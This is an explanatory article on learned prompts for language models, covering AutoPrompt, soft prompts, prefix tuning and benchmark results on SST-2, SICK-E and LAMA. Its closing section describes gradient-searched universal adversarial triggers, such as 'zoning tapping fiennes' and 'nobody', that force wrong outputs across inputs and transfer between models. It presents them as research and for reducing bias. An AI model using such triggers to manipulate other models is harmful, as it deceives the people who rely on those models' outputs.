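# Learned prompts for language models: gradient-guided prompt search, prefix tuning and soft prompts

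## Prompts, frozen models and the case for optimizing the prompt

A learned prompt is a prompt for a language model that a computer finds by optimization on examples of a task. A language model assigns probabilities to text, and a prompt is material placed around an input to make the desired answer the model's most probable output. That answer might be a French translation or a verdict on whether a film review is favorable. People usually write prompts in ordinary language, but in 2020 and 2021 several research groups computed them instead. Some were discrete prompts, which consist of entries from the model's vocabulary. Others were soft prompts, which are sequences of numerical vectors that need not correspond to any word. In its basic form, the technique leaves the model frozen, meaning that its weights, the millions or billions of numbers set by earlier training, do not change.

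### How a transformer processes a prompt

The models in this literature are mostly transformers, a neural network design that Vaswani, Shazeer and colleagues introduced in *Attention Is All You Need* (2017). Before a transformer can process text, a separate program splits it into tokens, which are common words, word fragments such as "ing" and "pre", or single characters. Devlin, Chang and colleagues presented Google's BERT model in *BERT* (2018). It has a vocabulary of 30,000 tokens, and many of the early prompt experiments used it. The model has a table that holds one vector, called an embedding, for each token in the vocabulary. An embedding has 768 numbers in the smaller version of BERT and 12,288 in GPT-3, which Brown, Mann and colleagues at OpenAI presented in *Language Models are Few-Shot Learners* (2020). The model looks up each token's embedding and typically adds a second vector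 that encodes the token's position. The rest of the network only does arithmetic on vectors, so it can process any vector of the right length, including one that is not in the table, and soft prompts depend on this.

The vectors pass through a stack of layers, 12 in the smaller BERT and 96 in GPT-3. Each layer computes a new vector for every position, and these intermediate vectors are called the model's activations. Within a layer, attention moves information between positions, and a small feed-forward network then transforms the vector at each position separately.

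Phuong and Hutter (2022), in *Formal Algorithms for Transformers*, set out the attention step as pseudocode. The layer multiplies the vector at each position by three learned matrices (and adds learned offsets) to get a query, a key and a value. To update a position whose query is q, it takes the inner product of q with the key kₜ of every position t in view. It divides each product by the square root of the key's length d, and converts the results into positive weights that sum to one:

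αₜ = exp(q·kₜ / √d) / Σᵤ exp(q·kᵤ / √d)

The output is Σₜ αₜvₜ, the sum of the values vₜ weighted by αₜ. A position's key thus determines how much of its value enters the sum. Real layers run several such computations in parallel. A prompt takes effect through attention. Its keys and values enter the sums at other positions and change the activations there, without changing any matrix in the network. After the last layer, one more matrix turns the vector at a position into a probability for each token in the vocabulary.

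Two types of model dominate the early studies. A masked model such as BERT fills in blanks. To train BERT, Devlin and colleagues selected 15 percent of the tokens at random, hid most of these, and had the model predict the originals from the text on both sides. An autoregressive model such as GPT-3 continues text by predicting each token from the ones before it, and its attention cannot reach later positions. T5, a Google model that also appears often, combines an encoder that reads the whole input with a decoder that generates the answer from left to right.

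Masked and autoregressive models suit different prompts. The survey *Pre-train, Prompt, and Predict* (Liu, Jiang and colleagues, 2021) distinguishes cloze prompts, which have a blank inside the text, from prefix prompts, which end where the answer should begin. To classify the review "I love this movie" with a masked model, one can append "Overall, it was a ___ movie" and compare the probabilities of "good" and "bad" in the blank. Someone must also choose which answer words represent each label. For an autoregressive model, a translation prompt can put "French:" before the input and "English:" after it.

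### Loss, gradients and freezing

Training needs a measure of error, called the loss. For language models, this is usually the negative logarithm of the probability the model gave to the correct token. A probability of 1 gives a loss of zero, a probability of 0.5 gives about 0.69, and a probability of 0.01 gives about 4.6.

The gradient is a list of slopes, one for each adjustable number, that tells how quickly the loss would rise if that number increased slightly. Gradient descent moves every number a small step against its slope and repeats this over many examples. With θ for the weights, L for the loss and η for the step size, the update is

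θ ← θ − η∇L(θ)

Software obtains the slopes by working backward from the loss through the layers, a procedure called backpropagation.

Freezing a model means leaving its parameters θ out of the update. The loss still depends on the input vectors, so backpropagation can still compute gradients for them. A researcher can therefore run gradient descent on a prompt without changing the network. This requires access to the model's internals, because an interface that only accepts and returns text supplies no gradients.

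### Fine-tuning or prompting

In 2020 the standard way to adapt a language model was full fine-tuning, which continues training on labelled examples of one task and updates all the weights. Devlin and colleagues did this with BERT and obtained a separate model for each task. The training took little computation, and they could reproduce any of their results from the pre-trained model in a few hours on a single graphics processor. But storage became a problem as models grew. A saved copy of a model the size of GPT-3, with 175 billion weights, takes up about 350 gigabytes according to *A Note on LoRA* (2024), so ten tasks would need 3.5 terabytes. Brown and colleagues estimated that fine-tuning also needed thousands to hundreds of thousands of labelled examples per task.

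Lightweight fine-tuning partly solved this problem by training a small number of parameters and leaving most or all of the original weights unchanged. Adapters, which are small trainable layers inserted between the existing ones, performed almost as well as full fine-tuning with only 2 to 4 percent more parameters, as Li and Liang note in *Prefix-Tuning* (2021). Slightly later, *LoRA* (2021) introduced a method that adds pairs of small trainable matrices to each layer.

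GPT-3 showed that a model could also perform a task without being trained for it. Brown and colleagues put a description of the task, some solved examples, or both into the model's input and let it continue the text. They called this zero-shot when the prompt contained only an instruction, one-shot when it contained one example, and few-shot when it contained as many examples as would fit in the context window, typically 10 to 100. The context window, the longest input the model accepts, was 2,048 tokens. One stored model could now be used for every task, and a new task required only writing a prompt.

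Researchers usually compared the two approaches on SuperGLUE, a set of eight English language-understanding tasks introduced by Wang, Pruksachatkun and colleagues (2019). In one task, the model answers yes-or-no questions about a passage. In another, it reads a statement such as "My body cast a shadow over the grass" and chooses which of two sentences is the cause. In a third, it decides whether a word has the same sense in two contexts. For example, "board" has different senses in "room and board" and "nailed boards across the windows". The overall score is the unweighted average over the eight tasks, out of 100, and estimated human performance is 89.8.

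With 32 examples per task in its prompt, GPT-3 scored 71.8. That beat the 69.0 of the larger BERT model, which had gone through fine-tuning on about 125,000 examples, and GPT-3 needed fewer than eight examples per task to pull ahead. But a fine-tuned T5-XXL, with 11 billion weights and so about sixteen times smaller than GPT-3, scored 89.3. Lester, Al-Rfou and Constant used this gap of 17.5 points in *The Power of Scale for Parameter-Efficient Prompt Tuning* (2021) to argue that hand-written prompts left much of a model's usefulness untapped. (T5's score depends on the version. The original paper, *Exploring the Limits of Transfer Learning with a Unified Text-to-Text Transformer* (2019), has 88.9.)

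Comparing GPT-3 with T5 doesn't isolate the effect of prompting, because the models also differ in architecture and training, and Brown and colleagues never fine-tuned GPT-3. *GPT Understands, Too* (Liu, Zheng and colleagues, 2021) compares hand-written prompts with fine-tuning on the same models. The prompts fell well short on LAMA, a test in which a model completes factual statements such as where Dante was born. The smaller BERT got 31.7 percent right with the test's hand-written prompts and 51.6 percent after fine-tuning. The largest GPT-2, an autoregressive predecessor of GPT-3, went from 22.8 to 44.9 percent.

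### Sensitivity to wording

One problem was that nobody could tell in advance which wording would work. Liu, Zheng and colleagues showed this with one LAMA relation, the country in which a place lies, using three prompts that an English speaker would take as the same question. BERT answered 31.40 percent of the items correctly when the prompt was "X is located in which country? Y.", where X is the place and Y the blank. Inserting "In" before the blank raised the figure to 51.08 percent. Changing "which country" to "which country or state" in the first prompt lowered it from 31.40 to 19.78 percent.

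Rewriting prompts by hand did not always help, either. Brown and colleagues tried several phrasings for the SuperGLUE task about word senses but found none that worked well, and GPT-3 scored 49.4 percent, no better than guessing. Li and Liang report that in preliminary trials, a plain instruction to summarize a table in one sentence worked with GPT-3 but failed with GPT-2 and BART, an encoder-decoder model. Choosing among candidate wordings also takes labelled data. Liu, Zheng and colleagues complained that this choice often required impractically large validation sets, and that in many cases prompt writers were in effect fitting their prompts to the test set.

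Models newer than those of 2020 are still sensitive to how a prompt is written. *Prompt-agnostic Language Models* (2026) cites a 2024 finding that accuracy can differ by up to 76 points between formats with the same meaning, though that is the most extreme case. In *Brittlebench*, Romanou, Ibrahim and colleagues (2026) altered the questions in six multiple-choice benchmarks without changing the correct answers, and recorded the largest loss of accuracy for each type of alteration. With paraphrases, this loss averaged 0.38 points for Claude Opus 4.5 and 5.66 points for GPT-5 running with minimal reasoning. With typos and irregular spacing, it averaged 6.49 and 9.32 points. A language model wrote the paraphrases, which may have made the questions easier to process. These tests differ too much from the LAMA example to establish a trend, but they suggest that some recent models are much less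 sensitive to phrasing than to typos and irregular spacing.

### The shared optimization problem

If wording matters this much and people cannot predict its effect, one response is to treat the prompt as something to optimize. Let x be an input, y its correct answer, p the prompt and [p; x] the two joined together. Given a set of labelled examples, the problem is to find

p̂ = argmaxₚ Σ log Pr(y | [p; x]; θ), with θ fixed

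where the sum runs over the examples. In words, choose the prompt that makes the correct answers most probable while the model's weights stay the same. Full fine-tuning maximizes the same kind of sum over θ instead. The prompt p is the same for every input, and its real test is on examples that played no part in the search. Some methods also place parts of p after the input or around the blank, which changes the template but not the problem.

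The formula contains no term for readability, so a prompt that looks like nonsense is a better solution than a clear instruction if it makes the right answers more probable.

The difficulty of the problem depends on what p may be. If p must consist of tokens, then with BERT's vocabulary there are about 2.4 × 10²² possible prompts of just five tokens, far too many to try. Gradient descent does not apply directly, because a small step from the token "country" does not land on another token. AutoPrompt, a method from 2020, uses gradients only to suggest which tokens to try. If p may be any sequence of vectors at the input, ordinary gradient descent works, and this approach is called prompt tuning. Prefix tuning trains vectors for the extra positions at every layer, not just at the input.

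Li and Liang rank these options by expressiveness. Free input vectors can do whatever a discrete prompt can, because they can equal the embeddings of real tokens. In an autoregressive model, vectors at every layer can do whatever a soft prompt at the input can, because they can equal the activations that the soft prompt would produce. In principle, a more expressive prompt can fit the training examples at least as well as a less expressive one, but gradient descent may not find the better solution, and that solution may not work as well on new inputs.

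In the table, n is the number of prompt positions, d the length of an embedding and L the number of layers. All the model's weights are fixed in every row.

| Kind of prompt | What is free to vary | Means of finding it |
|---|---|---|
| Hand-written | The wording | A person's judgment, trial and error |
| Learned discrete prompt | n tokens, each from the model's vocabulary | Search over tokens, with gradients as a guide |
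| Soft prompt at the input layer | n vectors, or n × d numbers | Gradient descent |
| Vectors at every layer | A key and a value for each position in each layer, or 2 × n × d × L numbers | Gradient descent |

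## Searching for prompt tokens with gradients

AutoPrompt builds a discrete prompt by swapping one token at a time. It uses gradients to predict which swaps might help, then runs the model to test the most promising ones. Shin, Razeghi and colleagues (2020) presented it as a way to find out what masked models such as BERT had learned before fine-tuning. Researchers often studied this with probes, small classifiers trained on a model's activations. A probe has weights of its own, so a high score may partly reflect what the probe learned, whereas a prompt adds no weights. Shin and colleagues treated a prompt's score as a lower bound on the model's knowledge, since another prompt might do better.

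### The template

A template fixes where the input, the trigger tokens and the blank go. The trigger tokens are the part that the search chooses, and they are the same for every input. For sentiment analysis, the template puts the review first, then the trigger tokens, then the blank. Shin and colleagues ran the search on the smaller BERT, with 110 million weights, and on RoBERTa, a model of the same design with 355 million weights and a longer training run. The best trigger tokens for RoBERTa turn the review "a real joy." into this prompt:

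> a real joy. atmosphere alot dialogue Clone totally ___.

A few tokens from the vocabulary serve as label tokens, which stand for the possible answers. For RoBERTa, "marvelous" and "philanthrop" count as positive, while "worse" and "incompetence" count as negative. To get the probability of a label y, AutoPrompt adds up the probabilities of its label tokens:

Pr(y | prompt) = Σ Pr(blank = w | prompt), summed over the label tokens w of y

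The label with the larger total is the answer.

A person still chooses the template's layout and the number of trigger tokens, but not the wording. Every trigger position starts as the mask token, which stands for a hidden word in BERT's training.

### The search

Shin and colleagues adapted the search from a 2019 method by Wallace and colleagues for finding adversarial triggers, which are token strings that make a model fail on any input. Each round tries to improve one trigger token:

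1. Run the model forward and backward on a batch of labelled examples. This gives the gradient of the correct label's log probability with respect to the embedding of the current trigger token.
2. Use the gradient to estimate, for every token in the vocabulary, how much the log probability would rise if that token took the current one's place. Keep the k tokens with the highest estimates.
3. Put each of these k candidates into the prompt and run the model forward on a second batch to see how probable the correct labels really become.
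4. Keep the best prompt and start the next round from it.

After each round, the method also scores the prompt on development data, which are labelled examples not used to choose the swaps. It returns the prompt with the best development score from the whole search.

The estimate in step 2 is a first-order approximation, which means that it treats the log probability as a straight-line function of the embedding. Let g be the gradient, e the embedding of the current token and e′ the embedding of a candidate. Then

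change in log probability ≈ (e′ − e) · g

The formula in Shin and colleagues' paper ranks candidates by e′ · g alone. Leaving out e · g does not change the ranking, because that term is the same for every candidate.

In an invented example with two-number embeddings, the gradient is (1.0, −0.5) and the current token's embedding is (0.2, 0.1). Candidate A's embedding is (0.9, 0.3) and candidate B's is (0.4, −0.8). The inner products with the gradient are 0.15 for the current token, 0.75 for A and 0.80 for B. Subtracting the current token's value gives estimated gains of 0.60 for A and 0.65 for B, so B ranks first.

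If the correct label had a probability of 0.40 before the swap, these gains would raise it to about 0.73 with A and 0.77 with B. But these are straight-line estimates based on the slope at the current token, and they tend to be less accurate for tokens farther away. B is at a distance of 0.92 from the current token and A is at 0.73, so the estimate for B is more likely to be far off. Running the model with each candidate might give a probability of 0.66 with A and 0.49 with B. The search would then keep A, which it would never have tested with a shortlist of one.

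The shortlist makes the search practical, because testing every token in BERT's vocabulary at one position would take 30,000 forward passes per batch. According to Shin and colleagues, building the shortlist takes about as much computation as one forward and one backward pass, and testing its k candidates then takes k forward passes, with k between 10 and 100 in the sentiment and inference experiments. An example command for sentiment analysis in ucinlp's *AutoPrompt*, the code repository of the group that developed the method, uses three trigger tokens, 100 candidates and 180 rounds. Such a run tests at most 18,000 swaps, a tiny fraction of the possible prompts, and it may stop at a prompt that no single swap improves even though a much better one exists.

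The full sentiment experiment used a lot of compute for its time. Shin and colleagues tried 24 combinations of the numbers of candidates, label tokens and trigger tokens, which took two days on eight GPUs, while fine-tuning BERT took a few hours on one. The resulting prompt, however, needs less storage than a fine-tuned model.

### Choosing the label tokens

For factual questions, the answer is a token, such as the name of a city, and sentiment has fairly obvious label words. But it is hard to think of a word to fill the blank between two sentences when neither implies nor contradicts the other, so Shin and colleagues automated the choice of label words as well.

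AutoPrompt first runs the frozen model on training examples and records the activation vector h at the blank. It then trains a logistic classifier on these vectors. The classifier learns one vector v and one offset β for each label, and gives the label a probability proportional to exp(h · v + β).

The method then scores every token in the vocabulary with the classifier. The last matrix of a language model contains an output vector u for each token, and a token is probable at the blank when h · u is large. The classifier likewise gives a label a high probability when h · v is large, so tokens whose output vectors resemble v tend to be probable in contexts that carry the label. To find these tokens, the method puts each u into the classifier in place of h and takes the highest-scoring tokens as the label tokens, after which it no longer uses the classifier.

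The results made sense for some labels but were baffling for others. In the repository's example for sentence pairs, the label tokens for contradiction are "Only", "Didn" and "BUT". Those for entailment, where the first sentence implies the second, are "Taiwan", "Ara" and "abet", and those for neutral pairs are "icy", "oder" and "agna".

### Sentiment and inference

The sentiment test was SST-2, the two-class version of the Stanford Sentiment Treebank, which consists of sentences from film reviews. Before running the search, Shin and colleagues wrote a prompt by hand for comparison. It follows the review with "this movie was ___" and uses "terrible" and "fantastic" as the label words. These are the percentages of test sentences that each method classified correctly:

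| Method | BERT | RoBERTa |
|---|---|---|
| Hand-written prompt | 63.2 | 85.2 |
| AutoPrompt | 82.3 | 91.4 |
| Linear probe | 83.4 | 88.8 |
| Full fine-tuning | 93.5 | 96.7 |

AutoPrompt beat the hand-written prompt by 19.1 points with BERT and 6.2 with RoBERTa. RoBERTa reached 91.4 percent accuracy with AutoPrompt, close to a fine-tuned BERT, without any change to its own weights. Fine-tuned RoBERTa still scored 5.3 points higher and made fewer than half as many errors.

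The trigger tokens may not account for all of the gain over the hand-written prompt. AutoPrompt could use up to five label tokens per class, while the hand-written prompt used one. In a separate analysis, going from one label token to three raised accuracy by about 5 points with BERT and 10 with RoBERTa, while changing the number of trigger tokens had little effect. Shin and colleagues did not test their hand-written template with the automatically chosen label tokens, so it is unclear how much the trigger tokens contributed, especially for RoBERTa.

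The second test was natural language inference, in which a model decides whether one sentence implies another, contradicts it or does neither (neutral). The test used SICK-E, a set of about 10,000 labelled sentence pairs. Always answering "neutral" is right 56.7 percent of the time. AutoPrompt scored only a little higher, with 62.3 percent for BERT and 65.0 percent for RoBERTa, and both fell short of linear probes on the same models.

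On a balanced version of the data with three equally common labels, BERT reached 55.4 percent and RoBERTa 69.3, compared with 33.3 for guessing and about 49.5 for the probes. On a balanced version with only entailment and contradiction, they reached 85.7 and 87.3 percent. Fine-tuned BERT scored much higher, with 95.6 percent on the two-label version and 84.0 on the three-label version, although Shin and colleagues call the results comparable. Both models were most reliable when they answered "contradiction". RoBERTa was right in 84.9 percent of these cases, compared with 65.1 percent when it answered "entailment" and 57.3 when it answered "neutral". Contradiction also had the most natural label tokens, including "Nobody" and "nor" for one of the prompts, so the method may work best where ordinary words fit the label.

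### Facts

*Language Models as Knowledge Bases?* (Petroni, Rocktäschel and colleagues, 2019) introduced LAMA, a benchmark of factual statements. LAMA stores each fact as a subject, a relation and an object, such as Dante, born in, Florence. Later prompt studies mostly use a subset of 34,039 facts from 41 relations in Wikidata, the structured database connected to Wikipedia. Each relation has one hand-written template, such as "[subject] was born in ___", and the answer must be a single token. The usual score is precision at one, the share of facts for which the model's most probable token is correct, averaged over the relations. The smaller BERT scored 31.1 percent, while always giving the most common answer for each relation would score about 22 percent.

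Petroni and colleagues noted that other templates sometimes worked better, and Jiang, Xu and colleagues (2019), in *How Can We Know What Language Models Know?*, searched for such templates automatically. Their collection of prompts, LPAQA, contains ordinary text from two sources, the first of which is Wikipedia. The method collects sentences that mention both the subject and the object of a known fact, and takes the words between them. For example, "Barack Obama was born in Hawaii" becomes "x was born in y". When the words that express the relation are not in the middle, as in "The capital of France is Paris", the method uses a grammatical analysis of the sentence to extract the phrase "capital of x is y".

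The other source of prompts is paraphrase. A translation system translates a prompt into German in seven ways, then translates each German version back into English in seven ways. The method keeps the English versions whose round trips are most probable. It then chooses which prompt to use by accuracy on training facts.

Some small changes in wording made a large difference. For the relation between a person and a religion, the mined prompt "x who converted to y" was 60 points more accurate than "x is affiliated with the y religion". Changing "plays in y position" to "plays at y position" raised accuracy by 23.2 points. The best single prompts were paraphrases of the hand-written templates, and they raised BERT's score from 31.1 to 34.1 percent. Prompts mined from Wikipedia reached only 31.4 percent on their own, but a weighted combination of many mined and hand-written prompts reached 39.6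 percent.

Shin and colleagues searched for a separate string of five or seven trigger tokens for each relation, using up to 1,000 training facts that did not overlap with the test set. They barred proper nouns and the answers to training facts from the prompts, so that a prompt could not contain common answers. With seven tokens, BERT's precision at one rose to 43.3 percent, and the correct token was among the model's ten most probable in 73.9 percent of cases, up from 59.5 percent with the hand-written templates. A single unreadable string per relation outperformed LPAQA's combination of many readable prompts.

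The results behind this average vary widely by relation. With five trigger tokens, AutoPrompt beat the hand-written template on 35 of the 41 relations. The table gives precision at one for six of them, with the best single LPAQA prompt in the middle column.

| Hand-written template | Hand-written | LPAQA | AutoPrompt |
|---|---|---|---|
| X plays Y music | 0.8 | 16.8 | 55.4 |
| X is affiliated with the Y religion | 0.6 | 59.8 | 75.3 |
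| X is located in Y (continent) | 25.4 | 18.6 | 70.4 |
| X was born in Y | 21.1 | 20.9 | 19.9 |
| X is a member of Y | 67.1 | 57.3 | 54.2 |
| X is the capital of Y | 73.9 | 59.8 | 40.2 |

Many of the largest gains came where the hand-written template was vague or awkward. LAMA uses "X is located in Y" for four relations, including one whose answers are countries and another whose answers are continents, so the template doesn't specify which kind of place to name. A prompt trained on continents can supply this information, even if it makes no sense as a sentence. For example, the search found "ediatric striker ice baseman defensive" for a player's position in a team, which is ungrammatical but full of sports vocabulary.

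The search did worst on "capital of", where precision fell from 73.9 to 40.2 percent. One prompt it produced was "X boasts native territory traditionally called Y", which doesn't describe a capital. The relation had only 310 training facts, which may partly explain the drop, although AutoPrompt improved on the hand-written template by 8 points for the official-language relation, which had 311. A plain English sentence that states the relation exactly is hard to improve on, and the search never starts from one.

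It is less certain that AutoPrompt's higher average comes from facts that BERT had already stored. On a second test set, drawn from the same source as the training facts, the hand-written templates scored 26.4 percent and AutoPrompt scored 45.6 percent. This 19-point gap was wider than the 12-point gap on the original test, as would be expected if the prompts had encoded some patterns in the training facts.

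On facts whose answers are single tokens for both models, AutoPrompt scored 45.2 percent with BERT and 40.0 percent with RoBERTa, the larger model. These scores are also lower bounds on what each model has stored, so they cannot show which has stored more, and Shin and colleagues did not claim that they could.

### Facts stated in the input

In relation extraction, the model receives a text that contains the answer. Shin and colleagues put a sentence about the subject before the usual prompt. For example, BERT received a sentence stating that an actor was born in Yokohama and had to fill in the actor's birthplace. With AutoPrompt, BERT answered 90.7 percent of these items correctly. A supervised relation extraction system from 2017 got 58.0 percent, even though Shin and colleagues had adjusted the scoring rules in its favor.

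BERT might have been able to give many of the answers without the text, so they replaced the true answers in the sentences with false ones, changing Yokohama to Yorkshire, for instance, and reran the search on altered data. BERT's score fell to 56.4 percent, while the supervised system stayed at 58.8. Much of the original 90.7 percent therefore came from what BERT had learned in training rather than from the sentence.

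The learned prompts were still better than readable ones at getting BERT to use the text. On the altered sentences, the hand-written LAMA templates scored 28.0 percent and the LPAQA prompts 30.8. Even with AutoPrompt, RoBERTa did much worse than BERT, scoring 60.3 percent on the original sentences and 29.0 on the altered ones.

In preliminary trials on two other tasks, QQP and RTE, neither hand-written prompts nor AutoPrompt did much better than chance. QQP asks whether two questions from the website Quora mean the same thing, and RTE asks whether a passage implies a given statement. Failure to find a prompt is weak evidence that a model lacks an ability, because the search is greedy and, as Shin and colleagues acknowledge, sometimes brittle. A low score may come from the model or from the search, which limits AutoPrompt's use for measuring what a model can do.

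### Small training sets

The first version of the AutoPrompt paper reported that, with only hundreds or thousands of training examples, learned prompts did substantially better than fine-tuning for RoBERTa. Shin and colleagues later corrected the figure behind this result, and in the corrected figure fine-tuning does better on sentiment. The correction weakens the original conclusion that prompting might be the better choice when data are scarce.

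AutoPrompt performed poorly in later comparisons when data were very scarce. *Dialogue for Prompting* (2023) reports few-shot results on four sets of reviews, with an average of 68.6 percent for AutoPrompt and 81.6 percent for a hand-written prompt. On SST-2, AutoPrompt scored 75.0, with a standard deviation of 7.6 points, and the hand-written prompt scored 82.8. In *RLPrompt*, Deng, Wang and colleagues (2022) attribute AutoPrompt's limited success in practice to unstable training. They replaced the gradient search with a small network trained by reinforcement learning to write prompts, which outperformed AutoPrompt on all their main benchmarks with 16 training examples per class.

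Zhou, Zhao and colleagues (2023), in *Revisiting Automated Prompting*, compared AutoPrompt's templates with hand-written ones using different amounts of training data. They also trained RoBERTa's weights, so their scores do not isolate the effect of the prompt. With eight examples per class, AutoPrompt got 51.7 percent on SST-2, where guessing would get about 50, and a hand-written template got 77.6. With 1,000 per class, the scores were nearly equal, at 92.5 and 92.3 percent. On MNLI, a larger inference test with three labels, AutoPrompt was still behind at 100 examples per class, with 42.3 percent against 74.1. Zhou and colleagues suspect the label tokens are the cause, because AutoPrompt has to infer them from the same few examples, whereas a person who picks "good" and "bad" already knows the language.

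Some of AutoPrompt's developers soon preferred fine-tuning for small datasets. In *Cutting Down on Prompts and Parameters*, Logan, Balažević and colleagues (2021) found that fine-tuning made careful prompts largely unnecessary. Adding only a blank to the input gave accuracy competitive with hand-tuned prompts. Training 0.1 percent of the weights was enough to match or beat standard fine-tuning.

### Templates written by T5

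A language model can also write the prompt. In *Making Pre-trained Language Models Better Few-shot Learners*, Gao, Fisch and Chen (2020) used T5, a model trained to fill in missing stretches of text. They gave it a review followed by a gap, the label word "great" or "terrible", and another gap. The text T5 put in the gaps became the template.

Because one template must suit every review, the method chooses each token by its total log probability over all the training examples. A search that follows about 100 partial templates at once produces many candidates. Gao and colleagues then fine-tuned RoBERTa with each candidate on 16 examples per class and picked the template that performed best on an equally small development set.

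The templates are mostly readable because T5 assigns high probability to text like that in its training data. For film reviews, the best three follow the review with "A ___ one.", "A ___ piece." and "All in all ___." Some templates are odd, such as one for sentence pairs that puts "no" after the blank whatever the answer is. Gao and colleagues also tried automating the choice of label words instead of the templates, using a search based on RoBERTa's predictions. One of the resulting sets used "Hi" as the word for entailment.

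These templates were roughly as good as hand-written ones. They scored 92.3 percent on SST-2, against 92.7 for a hand-written template, and 73.9 percent on RTE, against 69.1. On QQP, which was scored by F1, a measure that balances missed pairs against false alarms, they got 67.0, against 65.5. AutoPrompt had failed on RTE and QQP, but here RoBERTa was fine-tuned too. Without fine-tuning, the hand-written templates got 51.3 on RTE and 49.7 on QQP, so the better results on these tasks depended on fine-tuning.

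LPAQA and T5 keep their prompts readable by limiting the candidates to text that people or a language model would plausibly write. AutoPrompt can place any token at any position, except for tokens it specifically excludes. Jiang and colleagues tried gradient-guided search before settling on mining and paraphrasing, but dropped it because it was unstable and often produced unnatural English.

*Can discrete information extraction prompts generalize across language models?* (2023) found that AutoPrompt's strings worked better than LPAQA's more readable sentences on models other than the one used to find the prompts.

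AutoPrompt's need for gradients became a greater limitation as more models became available only through commercial interfaces. *LatentPrompt* (2025) credits it with pioneering the field but notes that it needs access to a model's internals and was demonstrated mainly on small models like BERT. Many newer methods need no gradients because they have the language model itself edit the prompt, as *Grammar-Guided Evolutionary Search for Discrete Prompt Optimisation* (2025) describes.

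## How learned prompts relate to adversarial trigger strings

A universal adversarial trigger is a short string that makes a model give a chosen wrong answer on almost any input from a dataset. Wallace, Feng and colleagues used gradients to find such strings in *Universal Adversarial Triggers for Attacking and Analyzing NLP* (2019), and Shin and colleagues adapted the search a year later to build AutoPrompt. Most earlier attacks on text models altered a single input, whereas a trigger also works on inputs its maker has never seen. Someone with access to a model's gradients can therefore find a trigger that anyone else can use.

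### Errors on almost any input

Wallace and colleagues attacked models already trained on a task. For sentiment analysis, they put three words in front of each film review and barred words that express sentiment, since adding "amazing" to a negative review could change what the review says. The search returned "zoning tapping fiennes", which cut a classifier's accuracy on positive reviews from 86.2 to 29.1 percent. Longer triggers lowered accuracy on positive reviews further, from 46 percent with one word to 13 percent with ten.

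On SNLI, a large collection of labelled sentence pairs for natural language inference, adding a single trigger word in front of the second sentence cut accuracy on entailment pairs from 89.94 to 0.55 percent. The word "nobody" made one model label 99.43 percent of these pairs as contradictions. Accuracy on pairs that really were contradictions fell much less, by 8 to 19 points on average. Wallace and colleagues suspect this is because the models took shared words as a sign of entailment, and a fixed trigger cannot increase the overlap between two particular sentences.

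Wallace and colleagues found the SNLI triggers using the averaged gradients of two models, then tested them on a third. Its accuracy on entailment pairs fell by about 90 points, slightly more than for the other two. Transfer was weaker in reading comprehension, where a model selects the answer to a question from a paragraph. One trigger made the target model answer "new york" to 46.7 percent of "where" questions, but it worked on less than 10 percent of them for each of three other models. A new search using two copies of the target model, trained from different random starting points, raised the rate from 5.9 to 30.7 percent on one of the three and from 9.4 to 14.4 percent on another, but did not help on the last of the three.

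### The origin of the token-swap estimate

Both methods use a gradient to estimate the effect of swapping one token for another, an idea from *HotFlip* (Ebrahimi, Rao and colleagues, 2017). HotFlip attacks classifiers that read text letter by letter. In one example, changing "mood" to "mooP" in a news item about a South African township changed the classifier's prediction from "World", at 57 percent confidence, to "Sci/Tech", at 95 percent.

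The method represents each character as a one-hot vector, which has a 1 in the place of that character and 0 everywhere else. Replacing character a with character b lowers one entry from 1 to 0 and raises another from 0 to 1. If J is the loss and xₐ and x_b are the two entries, then

change in loss ≈ ∂J/∂x_b − ∂J/∂xₐ

One forward and one backward pass give all these slopes at once.

The formula also applies to tokens because looking up an embedding is the same as multiplying a one-hot vector by the embedding table. The resulting estimate is the same as AutoPrompt's, except that it uses the loss instead of the correct label's log probability. Wallace and colleagues' main change was to average the gradient over a batch of inputs, which favors swaps that work on many texts rather than one.

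Ebrahimi and colleagues also found that altering letters had little effect on human readers, whose median accuracy in sorting the texts fell by only 1.78 points. But they saw that swapping whole words can change what a text means. If an attacker changes "good" to "bad" in "this was a good movie", the model should give a different answer. When they allowed only swaps likely to preserve the meaning, they could fool a sentiment classifier on just 2 percent of the reviews it had classified correctly.

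### The two objectives

Let w be the wrong label that an attacker wants. In the notation used earlier for learned prompts, the two problems are

adversarial trigger: p̂ = argmaxₚ Σ log Pr(w | [p; x]; θ)

learned prompt: p̂ = argmaxₚ Σ log Pr(y | [p; x]; θ)

The model's weights θ are fixed in both. The attacker's sum covers inputs whose correct label is not w, while the prompt's sum covers inputs of every class, each with its own correct label y. The remaining differences in the search are small. Wallace and colleagues start from a repeated word such as "the" and can keep several partial triggers at once, whereas AutoPrompt starts from mask tokens and keeps one prompt.

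The attacker has the easier problem because the target output w is the same for every input, so a trigger can succeed by pushing the model toward w regardless of the text. A learned prompt that pushed the model toward one answer in this way would be only 50 percent accurate on a balanced two-label task.

The same search can also reduce bias. Before AutoPrompt appeared, *Towards Controllable Biases in Language Generation* (Sheng, Chang and colleagues, 2020) used it to find triggers that made GPT-2 more likely to write neutral or positive text about two demographic groups and less likely to write negative text about either. In an automatic evaluation, these triggers always narrowed the gap between the groups in the share of negative text. One trigger for a dialogue model was "MITkjRole Advent agile pace", which looks as nonsensical as "zoning tapping fiennes". With a different objective, the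 same algorithm produced triggers that increased bias against a chosen group. *ROBBIE* (2023) later included the method among its techniques for reducing bias.

### Shortcuts in the data and dependence on the model

Adding "nobody" to the second sentence of an SNLI pair can change a model's judgment of how the two sentences are related, because some words in the second sentence occur unusually often with one label in the training data. "Nobody" has the strongest association with contradiction. Wallace and colleagues could build triggers from such associations without gradients. Putting "no" in front of the second sentence cut one model's accuracy on entailment pairs to 2.26 percent, and "tv" cut it to 1.45 percent. The models had learned a shortcut that usually gave the right answer on SNLI, and the search found triggers that exploited it. Word associations explained much less of the triggers'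 success in reading comprehension.

A learned prompt can exploit shortcuts too, since its objective rewards anything that makes the correct labels more probable on the training examples. AutoPrompt's lead is wider on facts drawn from the same source as its training facts, which is consistent with this. Because a shortcut improves a prompt's score, rather than causing errors as it does in an attack, it may go unnoticed until the data change.

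However, the SNLI figure probably overstates how often the models were wrong. Atanasova, Wright and Augenstein (2020), in *Generating Label Cohesive and Well-Formed Adversarial Claims*, found that triggers for inference tasks often reverse the meaning of the text they are added to. *Accountable and Explainable Methods for Complex Reasoning over Text* (2022) gives an example from fact checking, where adding "none" to a claim can mean that the evidence refutes it instead of supporting it. *Machine Understanding of Scientific Language* (2025) makes the same objection to the triggers for natural language inference, where the changed prediction can be correct. Reversed meaning can't be the whole explanation, because "championship" doesn't negate anything and still left accuracy on entailment pairs below 1 percent for all three models.

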